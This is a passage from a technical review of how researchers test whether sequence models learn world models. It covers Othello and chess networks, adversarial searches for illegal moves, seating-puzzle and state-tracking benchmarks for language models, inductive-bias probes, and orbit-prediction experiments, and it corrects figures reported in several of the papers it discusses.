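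The detour test gave similar results. At least 97% of the synthetic network's games were legal throughout with random detours on up to half the moves, and at least 96% were with adversarial detours. For the championship network, the share of legal games fell from 100% without detours to 66% when 1% of moves were random detours and to 5% when 10% were. The 100% may not mean much, because an Othello game has no origin or destination to vary, so a network that always plays its most probable move will repeat the same game unless someone changes the opening.

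The championship network had already done much worse than the synthetic one in the original next-token and probe tests, so Vafa and colleagues understate the older results when they write that those tests show the two networks "performing similarly". The gap is much larger in the new scores.

As with the taxi rides, training on random sequences worked much better than training on purposeful ones. The comparison is harder to interpret here because the synthetic network was trained on over 100 times as many games. The test also takes its prefixes from random games, which are unlike the tournament games used to train the championship network. That network clearly fails to recover the rules, but these results can't show how much of the failure is due to the small number of games and how much to the players' preference for good moves.

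### Seating puzzles

The third experiment tested language models available in 2024, and its results apply to those models. Vafa and colleagues first gave each model enough statements to determine where the three people sit, then asked about the arrangement. For the compression test, they gave each model two lists of statements that allow the same seating arrangements, and asked after each list whether a further statement was possible.

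| Language model | Accuracy on settled puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

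The paper gives conflicting figures for the best compression score. The main text puts every model at 40% or below, and an appendix gives the maximum as 0.35, but the table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The second-highest score is Mixtral's 0.35, so the authors may have written the text before adding Qwen. The table is the better source to cite.

GPT-4 solved every settled puzzle, where only one arrangement is left, but failed the compression test 79% of the time. Vafa and colleagues take such results to mean that a model can solve the puzzles without a coherent world model. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the compression test is harder. It often requires a model to keep track of several possible arrangements and determine whether a new statement fits any of them.

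A pair also fails if GPT-4's two answers disagree on just one of the five statements. If GPT-4 answered each question wrongly 16% of the time, independently of the others, its two answers would disagree on about 27% of statements and it would score 0.21. So the result could come from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. GPT-4 still didn't track these tiny states reliably, but the result doesn't show that it represented the same seating plan in two different ways.

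### Newer language models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the seating test on language models from 2025 or 2026. In several related recent benchmarks, a model is given the starting state, the rules and a list of changes, and has to work out the final state. These models apply rules given in the prompt, whereas the taxi and Othello networks had to learn theirs from examples.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without tools, on applying a list of changes to a grid of about 250 cells. The changes included reflecting a region and moving an object until it hits an obstacle. When the list was empty, all six models copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one change and 13% of the time after 64. This measure is also strict, because a single wrong cell counts as a failure. Most of Sol's wrong grids after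 16 changes had at most five wrong cells, but few did after 64.

Models' accuracy depends on the kind of update as well as the number of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares simple updates, such as setting a variable to 4, with harder ones, such as adding 5 to a variable or swapping two variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the simple updates. On the harder ones, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. To follow simple updates, a model only needs to find the last value each variable received, but with swaps, an early mistake can carry through to the end.

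*EnvSimBench* (2026) reports a similar split for language models that simulate an environment. With reasoning switched on, seven models gave the correct state on 99% to 100% of steps that left the state unchanged, but on 19% to 25% of steps that changed it.

These models are much better at using a state than at working it out. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly when it had to reconstruct the current state from a long series of rearrangements, and all 40 when the prompt gave the state. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly when it had to reconstruct the state and all 40 when it was given, although nine of its answers to the reconstruction questions were cut off before they finished.

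None of these benchmarks measures compression or distinction, because they compare each answer with the true state rather than with the answer to an equivalent history. Researchers could add that comparison fairly easily by writing two lists of changes that produce the same grid and asking the same questions after each. Asking each question several times would help separate real dependence on the history from the ordinary mistakes that complicate the seating results.

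## Searching for legal sequences that make a model fail

Balogh and Jelasity test a network by having a program play chess against it, using only legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Such a search may find a rare failure that averages over sampled states can hide, and anyone can then confirm the failure by replaying the game.

### Soundness and recovery

A network is sound if it chooses a legal token after every legal prefix that can be legally continued. Balogh and Jelasity mostly let the network choose its most probable token, so they need no acceptance threshold ε. The definition also covers worlds with infinitely many states, which no DFA can describe.

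Recovering a DFA means allowing every legal token and no illegal one. Soundness requires much less. On the line of three positions, for example, staying put (S) is always legal, so a program that always answers S is sound even though it ignores its input.

Recovery implies soundness. If a network recovers a DFA at some threshold ε, every legal token has a probability above ε and every illegal token has a probability of at most ε. The most probable token is therefore legal whenever a legal token exists. A single illegal top choice after a legal prefix rules out recovery at every threshold, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether 0.01 was the right threshold.

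### Learning from examples alone

Balogh and Jelasity concentrate on soundness partly because of a theorem E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner tries to identify the true language, a set of strings, from a list of possible languages. It eventually sees every string in the true language, one at a time and in any order, but never sees a string marked as wrong. It guesses a language after each string and succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language that a DFA can describe.

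Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the difficulty using sets of integers instead of strings. Suppose the true set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. An opponent shows the learner 0, then −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "everything from −1 upwards", because that may be the true set. The opponent then shows −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −2 upwards", then shows −3, and so on forever. The opponent ends up showing every integer, so the true set is all the integers, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

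Producing new members of the set is easier. Once the learner has seen 5, it can safely answer with any larger number, without knowing where the set starts.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, given examples from an unknown language on any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, valid strings. Their algorithm looks for languages on the list that fit the examples so far and are contained in every earlier language that also fits. The true language eventually qualifies permanently, and any qualifying language further down the list is a subset of it. The algorithm generates from the last qualifying language it has reached, so its strings are eventually valid even though it can't identify the true language. However, it may end up using only a narrow part of the true language.

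A sound chess network also has to reply to prefixes that someone else chooses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to such prompts, for example when the list consists of all context-free languages, which include every language a DFA can describe. But their guarantee is for a specially designed algorithm with an unlimited supply of examples, so it doesn't show that a transformer trained on a finite number of games will be sound.

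Gold's theorem also leaves open whether a network can recover the rules of chess, because it applies to learners that must succeed for every language on an infinite list. With a finite list, such as all DFAs up to some fixed size, a learner can eventually settle on the right language. Gold's setting also ignores how often each string appears, whereas random games contain each legal move at a predictable rate. The Othello network trained on random games came close to full recovery for the sampled states.

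### Five ways to choose a move

The program plays White and the network plays Black. On each turn, the program chooses among its legal moves by one of five rules:

- The illegal-move oracle finds, for each of its moves, the probability the network would give to its most probable illegal reply. It plays the move for which this probability is highest.
- The board-state oracle plays the move after which a linear probe makes the largest error in reading the board.
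- Adversarial detours, the rule that Vafa and colleagues used on taxi rides, plays the move to which the network gives the lowest probability.
- Random moves serve as a baseline.
- The network's own moves are a gentler baseline. The program plays the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability, so the network in effect plays both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected.

The illegal-move oracle must run the network on every possible move, which takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as adversarial detours. It also looks only one reply ahead. In cumulative Connect-4, a network that ignores the board makes illegal moves only when a column is full, so the oracle would have no basis for choosing between moves until some column had a single space left.

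### Attacking 24 chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained networks with 12 layers and 86 million weights on six datasets of chess games. Three contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

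They trained four networks on each dataset. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction and was the only one to learn from transcripts alone. Another learned to spread its probability evenly over all the legal tokens, so its training targets directly specified what was legal. The other two used the same objectives but also trained a linear board probe together with the network.

Each adversary played 1,000 games against each network, starting from different ten-move openings taken from the training data. The adversary won a game if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The table shows the share of games each adversary won against four of the next-token networks.

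| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Illegal-move oracle | Random moves | Detours | Board-state oracle | Network's own moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.886 | 0.419 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 0.999 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.779 | 0.408 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.172 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | about 0.39 | 0.107 | about 0.07 | about 0.06 | 0.287 |

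None of the 24 networks is sound. The network trained on 10 million random games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time in test games, yet the illegal-move oracle got it to choose an illegal move in 97% of games. An average-case test measures how often a network errs in the positions that ordinary games reach, so it can miss errors that an opponent can easily steer a game into. For this network, an opponent can do that from almost every opening.

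A weak adversary can also miss most of the problem. The illegal-move oracle was the strongest against every network, while detours did about as well as random moves. The synthetic Othello network's success against detours is therefore limited evidence that it would survive an adversary that looks ahead. (Detours are much more effective if the network sometimes picks a less probable token. When it sampled from its four most probable tokens, the success rate of detours against the 10-million-game network rose from 0.516 to 0.944.)

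### Long games, short games and strange openings

Game length affects these numbers. Many of the networks trained on large datasets suddenly become unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract representation of the board. But these networks, built like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never reached the later places, so the networks may be receiving meaningless input there.

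Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with LLaMA networks, which encode position differently. Some of these could continue past move 150, but they were even easier to break overall and made most of their errors before that point, so overlong games are not the only cause of unsoundness.

Against random moves, the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of games. It made an illegal move in 9.3% and wrongly ended 16.4%, which together account for only 25.7%. The paper doesn't explain the rest, which are probably failures after move 150. Against the illegal-move oracle, the same two kinds of error add up to 94.7%, almost the full 97.2%. Without late failures, the gap between the two adversaries would be even wider.

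The Lichess network's low rate of 0.107 against random moves is partly due to short games, which gave it fewer chances to fail. Its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, probably because a network that imitates human players soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. Counting only the failures in the breakdown, the Lichess network failed about once in 350 replies and the other network about once in 200, a much smaller difference than between their rates of 0.107 and 0.673.

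Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network also seemed sound because it steers games towards familiar positions, so they started games with random legal moves instead of openings from the training data. The illegal-move oracle's success rate rose from about 0.39 to 0.67 after 20 random moves, 0.79 after 40 and 0.86 after 60. Attacking with random moves also succeeded more often, reaching a rate of 0.50 after the 60-move openings.

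### Whether the networks use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several pieces of evidence that the board state their probes decode plays no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

The board-state oracle made the probes misread the board, but it won fewer games than random moves did against all twelve networks trained on random games. Training a probe together with the network didn't make the network much harder to break, even on the large datasets, where these joint probes read almost every square correctly.

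They also calculated which direction of change in the final-layer activations would most increase the probe's error, and which would most increase the error in predicting the next token. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network (average cosine similarity of at most 0.034).

Finally, they checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the board-state oracle would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. If a network relied on that board, its illegal moves should often be legal there. Only 14% were for the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, and 19% for the Lichess one. (The paper's main text reverses this ratio, but only the definition in the table's caption fits the argument.) The share was higher for networks trained on the small datasets. It peaked at 57.5% for a network trained on 500,000 high-quality games, so errors in that board may explain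 many of its illegal moves.

The choice of layer explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and the Othello work, where editing the board encoded in a network's activations changes its moves to match. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and edits that late had no effect on the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues. By then, a network may already have used the board to work out its moves.

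Chess networks show the same pattern. Karvonen deleted a piece by editing a single layer of his 8-layer network. When he edited layer 5, 85.5% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% when he edited the last layer and 41.0% when he made no edit. He had trained this network on Lichess games too, and Balogh and Jelasity took their Lichess dataset from his work.

The labels may also have weakened the probes. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as black or white, rather than as "mine" or "yours" as Nanda and colleagues did. Probes fitted after training got 95.5% of squares right for the next-token network trained on 10 million random games and 97.0% for the one trained on Lichess games. The probes trained jointly with a network were nearly perfect, so the labels can't explain their results. However, joint training may just have led the network to store a copy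 of the board that the probe uses but the part that predicts moves doesn't need.

The evidence shows that the final step from activations to moves makes little use of the board as decoded by these probes, but the networks may still use the board in earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit any activations. They have released their networks, and editing activations in the middle layers would be the most direct way to find out.

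### What one counterexample proves

A counterexample proves that a network is unsound, and therefore that it hasn't recovered the rules at any threshold, but not that it represents the board incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type, and only two types, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. Other types, such as moving a piece that is blocked or that must stay where it is to protect the king, were always among the most common. A network could make these mistakes if it represented the board correctly but had learned the rules poorly.

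In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár gave a network with 270 million weights the current board instead of the move list. The network never has to track the pieces, so its errors must come from how it applies the rules. On ordinary positions, all its moves were legal. On several kinds of position that the researchers had kept out of its training data, such as boards with three white queens, between 96% and 99.6% of its moves were legal. On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal.

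In one set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, each with a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Such a piece appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually handled these pieces correctly. By the definition of soundness, those four moves make the network unsound, just like a network that always plays illegally.

Soundness is too strict a test of whether a network has a world model, in the sense of a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept good approximations, and the taxi network trained on random walks had a usable map despite its illegal turns. Soundness is also too lenient, since the program that always stays put on the line passes without representing anything. The standard makes more sense where a single illegal output would do serious harm, whatever the network represents.

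Failing to find a counterexample proves little unless the search was strong. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest. With the same openings, it won 48% of games against the Lichess next-token network, up from about 39%. A published success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of openings from which an opponent could force an error. Two networks' rates are comparable only if the adversary, openings and maximum game length were the same. Reporting the number of replies before each failure would keep readers from mistaking short games for sound play.

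## Testing whether new learning follows the state

Decoding, compression scores and adversarial search all test a network without training it further. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues instead train the network a little more on small invented tasks and look at how it generalises. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which roughly states that no learning method beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. A method that does well on some functions must therefore do badly on others. A method's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to settle on when it has few examples. A network with a world model should be biased towards functions of the state. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

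### Random labels for states

For a world with finitely many states, Vafa and colleagues give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples, each a prefix paired with the label of its state. They then have it predict labels for 2,000 prefixes. They repeat this with 100 different datasets.

There is no right answer for a state that never appeared in the 100 examples, so the scores compare the network's predictions only with each other. Write m_D(x) for the prediction on prefix x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the state that x leads to. Let 1(y, y′) be 1 if y and y′ are equal and 0 if they aren't. The two scores are

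R-IB = E[1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′)],

where E averages over datasets and over pairs of prefixes. R-IB measures how often two prefixes in the same state get the same prediction (the bias towards "respecting" state). D-IB measures how often prefixes in different states get different ones (the bias towards "distinguishing" state).

For example, the prefixes S and RL end at position 1 on the line, and R and RS end at position 2. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain S and R with their labels. A learner that uses the position gives RL the label of S and RS the label of R. A learner that uses only the first move gives both RL and RS the label of R. The table lists both learners' predictions for S, RL, R and RS, in that order.

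| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Follows the position | Follows the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The position learner always makes the same prediction within a position, so its R-IB is 1. Its predictions for different positions differ under two of the four labellings, so its D-IB is 1/2. The first-move learner always makes the same prediction for R and RS but does so for S and RL only half the time, so its R-IB is 3/4. Of the four pairs that cross the two positions, it separates S from R and from RS half the time and never separates RL from R or RS, so its D-IB is 1/4.

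Vafa and colleagues publish their scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They give no formula for the conversion, but 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB fit the description:

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the position | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the first move | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
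| Flips a coin for every prefix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Neither score means much alone. A constant answer is perfect on R-IB, and coin-flipping is perfect on D-IB.

### Five architectures on the line and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on five kinds of network: two older recurrent ones (an RNN and an LSTM), a transformer, and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which, like the recurrent networks, carry a summary of the past from token to token. They pretrained each on random walks along a line and on Othello games. Each network's most probable move was legal 100% of the time on the five-position line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks with random weights in the same way. Standard errors are at most 0.034.

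| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
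| Mamba, untrained | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

On the line, pretraining raises both scores for every architecture except the transformer, whose D-IB falls. The scores are high when the line has only two positions and drop as it gets longer, and the transformer consistently scores lowest. So a network can predict a legal move every time on a line of five positions and still not generalise cleanly by position.

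The Othello results are harder to interpret because the untrained transformer scores about the same as the pretrained one on one measure (0.708 against 0.703) and much higher on the other (0.843 against 0.624). The untrained network has random weights and has never seen a game of Othello, so it can't have a world model. Pretraining also lowers D-IB for the other four architectures.

### Counting moves

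The choice of Othello prefixes probably explains part of this. In ordinary random games, two prefixes that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass the test by recognising rearrangements. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues picked a single board and used 210 ten-move openings that reach it, all rearrangements of the same ten moves. They took every prefix of these openings, 2,100 in all.

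A learner could still score well with an even simpler shortcut, using only the number of moves. Each move adds one disc, so two prefixes that lead to the same board always have the same length. The learner would always make the same prediction for both, so its R-IB would be 1. About 90% of random pairs from the 2,100 prefixes differ in length. The learner's predictions for these pairs would differ half the time, giving it a rescaled D-IB of about 0.9. None of the ten networks scores that high on both.

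An untrained transformer, whose weights are random, may still benefit from this shortcut because the vector it receives for each place in the sequence gives it the number of moves. An untrained RNN receives no such vector, and its scores of 0.228 and 0.990 are close to those of coin-flipping.

Random labels may also penalise a good representation. A network that stores the board square by square will tend to give similar predictions for boards that differ in one or two discs, but the labels for those boards are unrelated. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. The pretrained transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363 with 10 examples per task, and 0.578 and 0.853 with 500.

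Pretraining helps on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. It also improved the other four architectures on all three tasks.

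They use these tasks to validate the probe. They combine its scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), report correlations with accuracy of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But the published correlations are unsigned. Recalculating them from the paper's tables, over all ten networks, gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio (0.228 / 0.010 = 22.8) and nearly the worst accuracy. The correlations therefore don't support the Othello scores.

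### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If networks don't generalise by the exact board, they may generalise by a coarser grouping. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group together boards with the same set of legal next moves, because next-token training directly rewards only predicting those moves. The researchers offer two lines of evidence for this.

Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often predicted it incorrectly, but the predicted board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. The Mamba models showed this throughout fine-tuning. The result is less surprising if a board can contain many errors without its legal moves changing. Corrupting the same number of squares at random would provide a baseline.

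For the other, they split D-IB in two, with one score for pairs of states that have the same legal next moves and one for pairs that don't:

| Pretrained network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
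| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separates states less well when their legal moves are the same, but none merges such states completely, or the scores would be 0. States with the same legal moves also tend to be alike in other ways. On the five-position line, pairs with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. A network that confused nearby positions, regardless of their legal moves, would therefore also separate pairs with the same legal moves less well.

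Grouping also explains almost none of the low overall scores in Othello. The transformer's D-IB is 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over those with different legal moves. These scores can be this close only if about 1% of pairs or fewer have the same legal moves. Even if the transformer separated those pairs perfectly, its overall score would hardly change.

A milder version of the idea has independent support. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained their own Othello network and fitted linear probes to the squares that affect which moves are legal next and to the squares that don't. The probes were less accurate on the squares that don't at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but their accuracy on these squares was still better than chance.

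Rofin and colleagues explain both findings by tracing where the training signal comes from. The error on the next move trains the network to track only the squares that affect that move. But later positions use the activations from earlier ones, so errors on later moves also shape what the network stores at the current one. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so it carries over what it learns to compute at positions where a square matters to positions where it doesn't. These two indirect signals are weaker in total than the direct one, but they are enough for the network to learn the rest of the board.

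### Comparing a network with an oracle

Planets don't come in a finite number of states, and two orbits almost never share one exactly. Vafa and colleagues therefore generalise the probe by asking how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))],

where ℓ is a measure of error and the minimum runs over a chosen set of functions h. The closer Î is to zero, the more closely the two predictions move together from one dataset to the next.

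They then compute the same quantity, I*, for an oracle. The oracle receives the true state and fits each dataset with the best function of the state from an allowed class, such as the linear functions. Pairs of inputs with similar states get similar predictions from the oracle, so their I* is near zero. The investigator sorts pairs into bins by I* and plots the average Î in each bin:

IB(a, b) = E[Î(X, X′) | a ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ b].

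If the network generalises like the oracle, the points lie on the diagonal. With binary labels, finitely many states and an unrestricted oracle, I* takes only two values, and the plot reduces to R-IB and D-IB, apart from a change of sign.

### Planets without gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded each system as 1,000 positions, either a week or six months apart, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions explain, was above 0.9999 on new systems. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet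 doesn't move.

Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the rest of an orbit, so these make up the state. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. Afterward, the transformer often made different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

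They also fine-tuned it to predict gravity itself. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². With 1% of the true forces on our own solar system's planets as training data, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the size of the force in 9,000 systems, plus two points from each test system, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

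| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Only two of the five laws contain the distance. The procedure found the correct law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that looked up the two training points nearest in state, so it works when the predictions are good.

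Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search can easily return a different poorly fitting one each time. The experiment does show a serious failure, since the network did not learn an inverse-square law from thousands of labelled systems.

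They also tested three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five systems. Each prompt gave 450 positions and ten force values, without identifying the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test was small and the models have since been superseded.

### Changing the tokens and the context

The failure may come from the way this transformer receives its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the released network's 7,000 coordinate tokens don't represent position accurately. As with the squares in Othello-GPT, nothing in the input shows which tokens stand for neighbouring bins. The best linear map from tokens to coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions inaccurately will also get distances wrong, and therefore forces.

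On simpler data, using fewer bins made the network's internal map of positions much more accurate. Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained new transformers to output coordinates as numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the input positions during training fixed this. With the noise tuned, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks with bins.

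The accuracy of the linear probes depended on the network's context length. When the network had 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it had only the last two positions, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian, because it seems to continue a curve, and the short-context one Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

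The Newtonian result is less striking than it sounds. The sun has a fixed mass and position in these simulations, and over a short time step Δt the force per unit of mass is approximately

(r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)) / Δt².

Here r(t) is the planet's position, so the formula needs only the two inputs and the correct output. Any network that predicts well from two positions has nearly computed the force already. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a representation is nearly trivial if a simple map can recover it from the input and output. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their networks would learn forces from a few labels.

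Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did fine-tune on forces. They kept the 7,000 bins, used a transformer of about the same size, and gave it 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by their cosine with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A network with ordinary next-token training scored 0.337 on average. A network that predicted movements relative to the star and learned how its activations should change as a planet moves scored 0.544.

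This improvement comes from a single pretraining run, and the force directions are still often wrong. But it suggests that how a network receives positions affects what it can learn later. The variant with the most accurate orbits in ordinary tests did not learn force directions best.

### Whether fine-tuning finds what is there

A network may contain the state and still fail the test if fine-tuning damages or bypasses it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeat the orbit experiment to support this objection. They fitted a linear probe for force to a pretrained transformer with 109 million weights, without changing those weights. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation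 was 0.05.

They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning weakened the encoding of speed and distance but not mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses.

That fits the original test on our own solar system, which has one star, but not the larger experiment behind the five formulas, where star masses varied and the network still failed. The frozen network also doesn't contain all of Newton's law. The probe's forces were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them was a 1/r² term plus a remainder, without the product of the masses.

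Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have known more than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict a simulated supernova badly. Linear probes for energy reached correlations of only about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The fine-tuned network had presumably learned the task from the new labels, so its success was not evidence of what it knew before.

Sometimes fine-tuning leaves a good map in place but doesn't connect new facts to it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 cities, each identified only by a code number. A map of the world appeared in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also answer every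 other kind of question about the new cities to a significant degree. When it was fine-tuned on distances, it could answer only distance questions about them, so a test that used distances for fine-tuning would have missed the map.

The reply is that a world model ought to be useful. Vafa and colleagues note that people use pretrained networks as tools for new tasks, and a network that has the right state should need few examples to learn a function of it. If ordinary fine-tuning can't use the state a probe finds, that state is of little use to someone who plans to fine-tune the network. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta and Leslie, 2025) supports the expectation that a world model helps with later learning. Among transformers trained on Rubik's Cubes, those from which probes could read the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning,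 especially on hard positions.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, report evidence for both sides. They pretrained 278 copies of a city network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They fine-tuned each copy to compute angles among cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, then tested it on questions that mixed cities from both regions. The copies' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

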